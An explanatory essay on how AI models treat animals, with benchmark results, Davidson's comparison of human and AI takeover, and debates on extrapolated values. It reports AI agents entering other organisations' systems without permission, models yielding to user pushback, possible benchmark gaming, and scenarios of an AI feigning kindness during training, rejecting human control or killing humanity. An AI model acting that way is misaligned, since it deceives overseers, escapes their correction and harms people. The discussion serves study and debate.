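The researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so a model that simply gave customers what they seemed to want would score badly, even without any hostility to animals. A human travel agent might well have booked the bullfight too. But in practice, an obedient AI would harm animals by filling harmless-sounding requests in the most obvious way, without anyone ordering it to be cruel.

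The researchers then told the models that they worked for an ethical travel company that favoured experiences good for people, animals and places, but didn't say which activities to avoid. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94 percent. Most of these models could evidently recognise the harm to animals, but they seldom acted on it unless the company's instructions gave them a reason to. The mildly kind controller would be like a customer who gives no such instructions, since he rarely thinks to mention animals.

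The models also protected some animals far more than others. They avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when its effect on animals got more attention in news reports, internet searches and Wikipedia. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from just 13 activities. If it holds more widely, such models would do little to protect fish, because few people discuss how fish die.

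It is easier for an AI system to refuse its owner once than to keep refusing when the owner argues. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 1,088 conversations. Each began with an ordinary question, such as one from a farmer whose consultant had recommended separating calves from their mothers at birth to save labour. The user then asked directly about the animals' welfare and pushed back against the model's answer in three further messages, objecting, for example, that stricter standards would devastate farmers and raise prices.

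Models that raised animal welfare unprompted were not always the ones that held their position. Four of the seven changed rank between the two measures, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell from fifth place to last. The models generally defended pets more firmly than wild animals, and wild animals more firmly than farmed animals and invertebrates. The exact scores are not very reliable, because other AI models did the grading. On a scale from 0 to 1, these graders scored the models' firmness 0.27 higher on average than human reviewers did, and the human reviewers often disagreed with one another.

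### Bias towards humans and pets

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) studied models' moral judgements more directly. They collected 1,003 statements that took the use of animals for granted, such as praise for goose liver from someone who didn't care how it was made. On average, models classified 86 percent of them as speciesist but only 34 percent as morally wrong. The models condemned the use of animals for fur more often than for meat, as people in Western countries tend to do. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more critical.

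The models mostly complied when the researchers asked them to continue sentences about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, but objected 95 percent of the time when the sentences were about cats, dogs and dolphins.

Comparisons with people gave mixed results. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more speciesist attitudes, Americans had averaged about 3.6, and the seven models tested averaged between 1.8 and 3.3. But when the models had to choose between two sinking boats, they nearly always saved one human rather than dogs or pigs, even 100 of them, and did so more consistently than human adults.

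A third test, in which a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for only one, suggests an explanation. People favoured the human even when told that the chimpanzee was equally or more intelligent. The models showed no preference when the two were equally intelligent, and five of the seven favoured a more intelligent chimpanzee over a less intelligent human. The models may therefore give more weight to mental capacity than to species, which is closer to Kagan's hierarchy than to Williams's loyalty to humans. This would be worrying in a superintelligence, because it might use the same reasoning to put more capable digital minds ahead of humans. But the evidence for this weighting is thin, because the test drew attention to intelligence and the questions may have been in the models' training data.

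The best-known benchmark for models' reasoning about animals is ANIMA, which was Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* until its developers renamed it in May 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *ANIMA* page, it covers 13 aspects of moral reasoning, including whether a model admits uncertainty and favours actions that reduce suffering. *Which AI Cares Most About Animals?*, a website that compares models' results, describes a version in which each model answers 114 questions ten times and another AI model grades the answers. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* tested the benchmark by instructing one model to reason from different views, ranging from Descartes-style belief that animals have no minds to opposition to speciesism. The benchmark ranked these versions in the right order, so it seems to measure something real about a model's answers.

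Digital minds may fare worse than animals. A wider benchmark, *MORU*, found models consistently weak at taking precautions about unfamiliar kinds of beings, but good at other things, such as respecting human autonomy.

### What developers promise

AI companies publish some of the principles they try to teach their models. OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, doesn't mention animals. CaML, a research group that helped to create several of these benchmarks, reports that Anthropic explicitly asks its Claude models to consider animal welfare in the document describing the character it wants them to have. The group therefore regards Claude's poor scores as a failure of alignment. In an earlier version of the travel test, a one-sentence request to consider all sentient beings raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 33 to 81 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from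 31 to 35 percent.

A written principle may have little effect if the model has also learned to please its users. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* reports that most current models call animal welfare important when asked, but that they differ most in whether they defend it when a user objects or it conflicts with something else.

Brazilek and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats non-human welfare as a matter of systemic risk. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* describes a public ranking of models, which its makers hope will put pressure on companies. A company could respond by training its models to do well on the tests without changing how the models behave when used on a farm.

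### A human takeover compared with an AI takeover

If people use AI badly, perhaps AI would do better without them. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, asks whether it would be worse for a human to seize the world with AI's help or for an AI to seize it for itself. His argument starts with a comparison of averages:

1. People fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than people.
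2. This difference has a cause. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty when these paid, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it far more closely.
3. Future AI systems will therefore probably have better values, by human standards, than a person picked at random.

The comparison has to be between the people and the AI systems that would actually seize the world, because an average person or AI is unlikely to do so. Both groups probably have worse values than average.

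Davidson thinks this correction could count against AI more than against humans. We know roughly how much human values vary, but an AI's values could be very strange, so their possible range is wider. To see why the range matters, suppose moral character is scored on an invented scale, the scores of both humans and AIs follow a bell curve, and only those who score below 30 would seize power.

| | Humans | AI systems |
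|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 60 |
| Range containing about two-thirds of the group | 40 to 60 | 30 to 90 |
| Share who score below 30 | 2 percent | 16 percent |
| Average score of those below 30 | 26 | 14 |

The average AI is 10 points better than the average human, but the average AI that seizes power is 12 points worse than the average human who does.

Davidson then argues that this picture underrates AI. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on how much they respect rules and other people's freedom. Developers might succeed in making an AI kind but fail to make it accept human control, and it could then take over with good intentions. If half the AIs that take over are like this and average 60, while the other half still average 14, the overall average is 37, higher than the 26 for the humans in the table.

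Humans who seize power could also be worse than the table suggests, because malevolent people may be more likely to win it. A person might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, while an AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to torture anyone. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human would. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he calls his essay a rough research note.

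He also doubts that AI will stay as kind as he finds it today. Developers may increasingly train models by automatically rewarding them for finishing tasks, which would teach them to be productive rather than good. In 2026, developers disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, so a model's kindness in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave when given a task.

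### Whether a kind AI would stay kind

Davidson's essay, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, also started a long argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, commented that he agreed with Davidson if alignment turns out to be easy, but not if it is hard. He argued that if it is hard, an AI is more likely to take over and likely to have worse values when it does.

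Several readers denied that good behaviour shows good values. A clever enough AI would have a reason to behave well during training whatever its goals were, because developers would otherwise change it. Training would then reward both a kind AI and one that was behaving well only until it had a chance to pursue other goals. One reader compared Claude to an alien that lands on Earth and realises that humans will kill it if it isn't nice.

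Another reader answered that if something plays a kind character in every relevant situation, there is no point in saying it isn't really kind. This is a fair reply about ordinary conversations, but the question here is what an AI would do once it had actually taken control of the world, and nobody can safely test that.

An AI might also learn the wrong goal without hiding anything. One commenter recalled a network that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers, because rulers appeared in the pictures of tumours. Researchers could work out what had gone wrong, but the commenter expected such mistakes to be harder to understand in more complex systems.

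Readers also disagreed about human survival. One argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while many of the goals an AI might have would lead to extinction as a side effect. Another replied that conquerors have always needed other people, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he liked with a machine. The first reader still thought survival made an enormous difference, because survivors might one day build a better world. A human ruler can also die or change his mind, although an AI could help him avoid both.

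Davidson's case looks strongest to someone who mainly wants to prevent severe suffering. An AI indifferent to people might kill them all, but it would be less likely than a vengeful dictator to keep them alive in torment. Someone who judges by total welfare has more reason to prefer a human dictator, because good lives could continue under one.

The comparison of averages is less encouraging for pigs than it sounds, because Davidson scores AI by human moral standards, and most people's standards allow them to eat pork. An AI could meet those standards better than any human does and still run the controller's new farm, since refusing would require better standards than ours.

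### What people would want if they knew more

One way to get better standards is to base them on what people would come to believe rather than what they believe now. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed giving an AI the goal of "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would do what humans would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

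If a man asks for the box on the left because he thinks it contains a diamond, a friend who knows the diamond is in the box on the right would hand him that one instead. Yudkowsky's AI would apply the same reasoning to everyone's deepest values. It would build a detailed model of each person's mind, work out how that person's wishes would change with more knowledge and time to think, and act where the resulting wishes agreed. It would make these changes only in the models, without altering anyone's brain.

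Yudkowsky's proposal avoids locking in the morality of any one period, but somebody still has to decide whose minds the AI should model. He chose all humans alive at the time. The philosopher Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that this leaves out most of the beings the AI would affect.

Moret asks readers to imagine a version that modelled only men, or only the head of the company that built the AI. After enough reflection, men might want to treat women as equals, and the company's head might want to treat everyone fairly. Most of us would still refuse the risk. Moret thinks animals face a bigger risk, because reflection is less likely to make humans care fully about animals than to make one group of humans care about another. The history of farming gives some support to this view.

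He adds that animals and digital minds are easier than humans to harm on a vast scale, partly because wild animals keep reproducing without anyone's help and because people who suffer try to escape or fight back.

The main reply is that animals don't need their own place in the process because humans would include them anyway. If animals ought to count, people who knew more and thought longer would realise it, and the AI would act accordingly. Evidence that philosophers object to eating meat more often than other people do gives this reply some support, as does the fact that most people profess more concern for animals than they show.

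Moret answers that Yudkowsky can't consistently treat the choice of whether to include animals as unimportant. Yudkowsky has also argued that including animals might lead to results humans would hate, and that it would be unfair to people who don't want animals included. Both arguments assume that including animals would change what the AI does. Moret adds that small children have no more say than animals in how anyone designs an AI, yet Yudkowsky would include children.

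Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of every sentient being that exists, and adding new beings as they come into existence. He excludes beings that the AI merely expects to exist, because if they counted, the AI could create enormous numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and let them outweigh everyone else. A lion might want to hunt, but its prey would want just as strongly not to suffer, and there are far more prey than predators.

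The number of animals causes a different problem. If a quintillion insects and other small animals each counted as much as a human, they would together outweigh humanity by about 125 million to one. Hardly anyone would accept that, so someone would have to decide how much weight to give a beetle before switching the AI on, which is the kind of judgement that coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to spare designers.

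Moret isn't sure anyone should try his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering, a mistake that an AI with no interest in digital minds would be less likely to make. A programming error could even reverse the goal. Pushing for the proposal might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

Anima International suggests looking for the smallest set of values that would make an AI reliably good for animals, which might be compassion and fairness towards any being that can suffer. It would leave harder questions to the AI, such as whether to change nature so that wild animals suffer less, or whether it would be acceptable to breed pigs that enjoyed life in a factory farm. Anima International doesn't rely on intelligence alone to make an AI compassionate towards animals, since many highly intelligent people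 who believe deeply in fairness give animals almost no weight.

### A benevolent AI that nobody controls

In a podcast interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, Peter Singer said the real question is whether a superintelligent AI would be benevolent. If it were, he thought it would produce a better world even if humans didn't control it, which is further than most people who write about AI safety are willing to go. Human interests would count, but those of animals or AI might sometimes outweigh them, and he thought this would still be a good outcome.

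Other people have placed fewer conditions on welcoming successors to humanity. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all, since humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist for favouring humans over digital life.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares answer such views on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they do care about minds in general, including minds that run on computers and have values nothing like ours. They even think humanity should build superintelligence someday. But they expect it to be a disaster for nearly everyone if developers build it soon, for three reasons:

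1. A superintelligence might not be conscious, so its success might benefit nobody.
2. Even if it were conscious, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds.
3. Most possible minds don't value variety or tolerance, and one that wanted all available resources would leave no room for any others.

Soares illustrates this with a story in which an AI kills humanity, along with the young civilisations of other planets, and fills many galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. The shows satisfy goals that the AI picked up in training. They have no audience, and the AI feels nothing. Soares's point is that a future can be complex and full of activity without being good for anyone.

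Singer could accept all of this. He said that a benevolent superintelligence would be good, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers are very unlikely to build one with present methods. The travel test is weak evidence on this question, since a model that books a bullfight to please a customer is very different from a superintelligence with goals of its own. But the test does show that developers have not yet made models reliably act on the concern for animals that those models express, which is a much easier task than building the benevolent superintelligence Singer hopes for.

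Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might find the puppet shows less frightening than Soares does, because nobody in those galaxies is in pain. The story is terrible mainly because the AI kills people and aliens and good lives are never lived. A universe full of farms or suffering digital minds could be worse, and an AI that faithfully served careless humans might be more likely to produce one.

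Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to stop and learn much more before building a superintelligence. That would give people time to work out which values to give it, but farmed animals would continue to suffer during the delay unless people stopped farming them, which they could do without a superintelligence.
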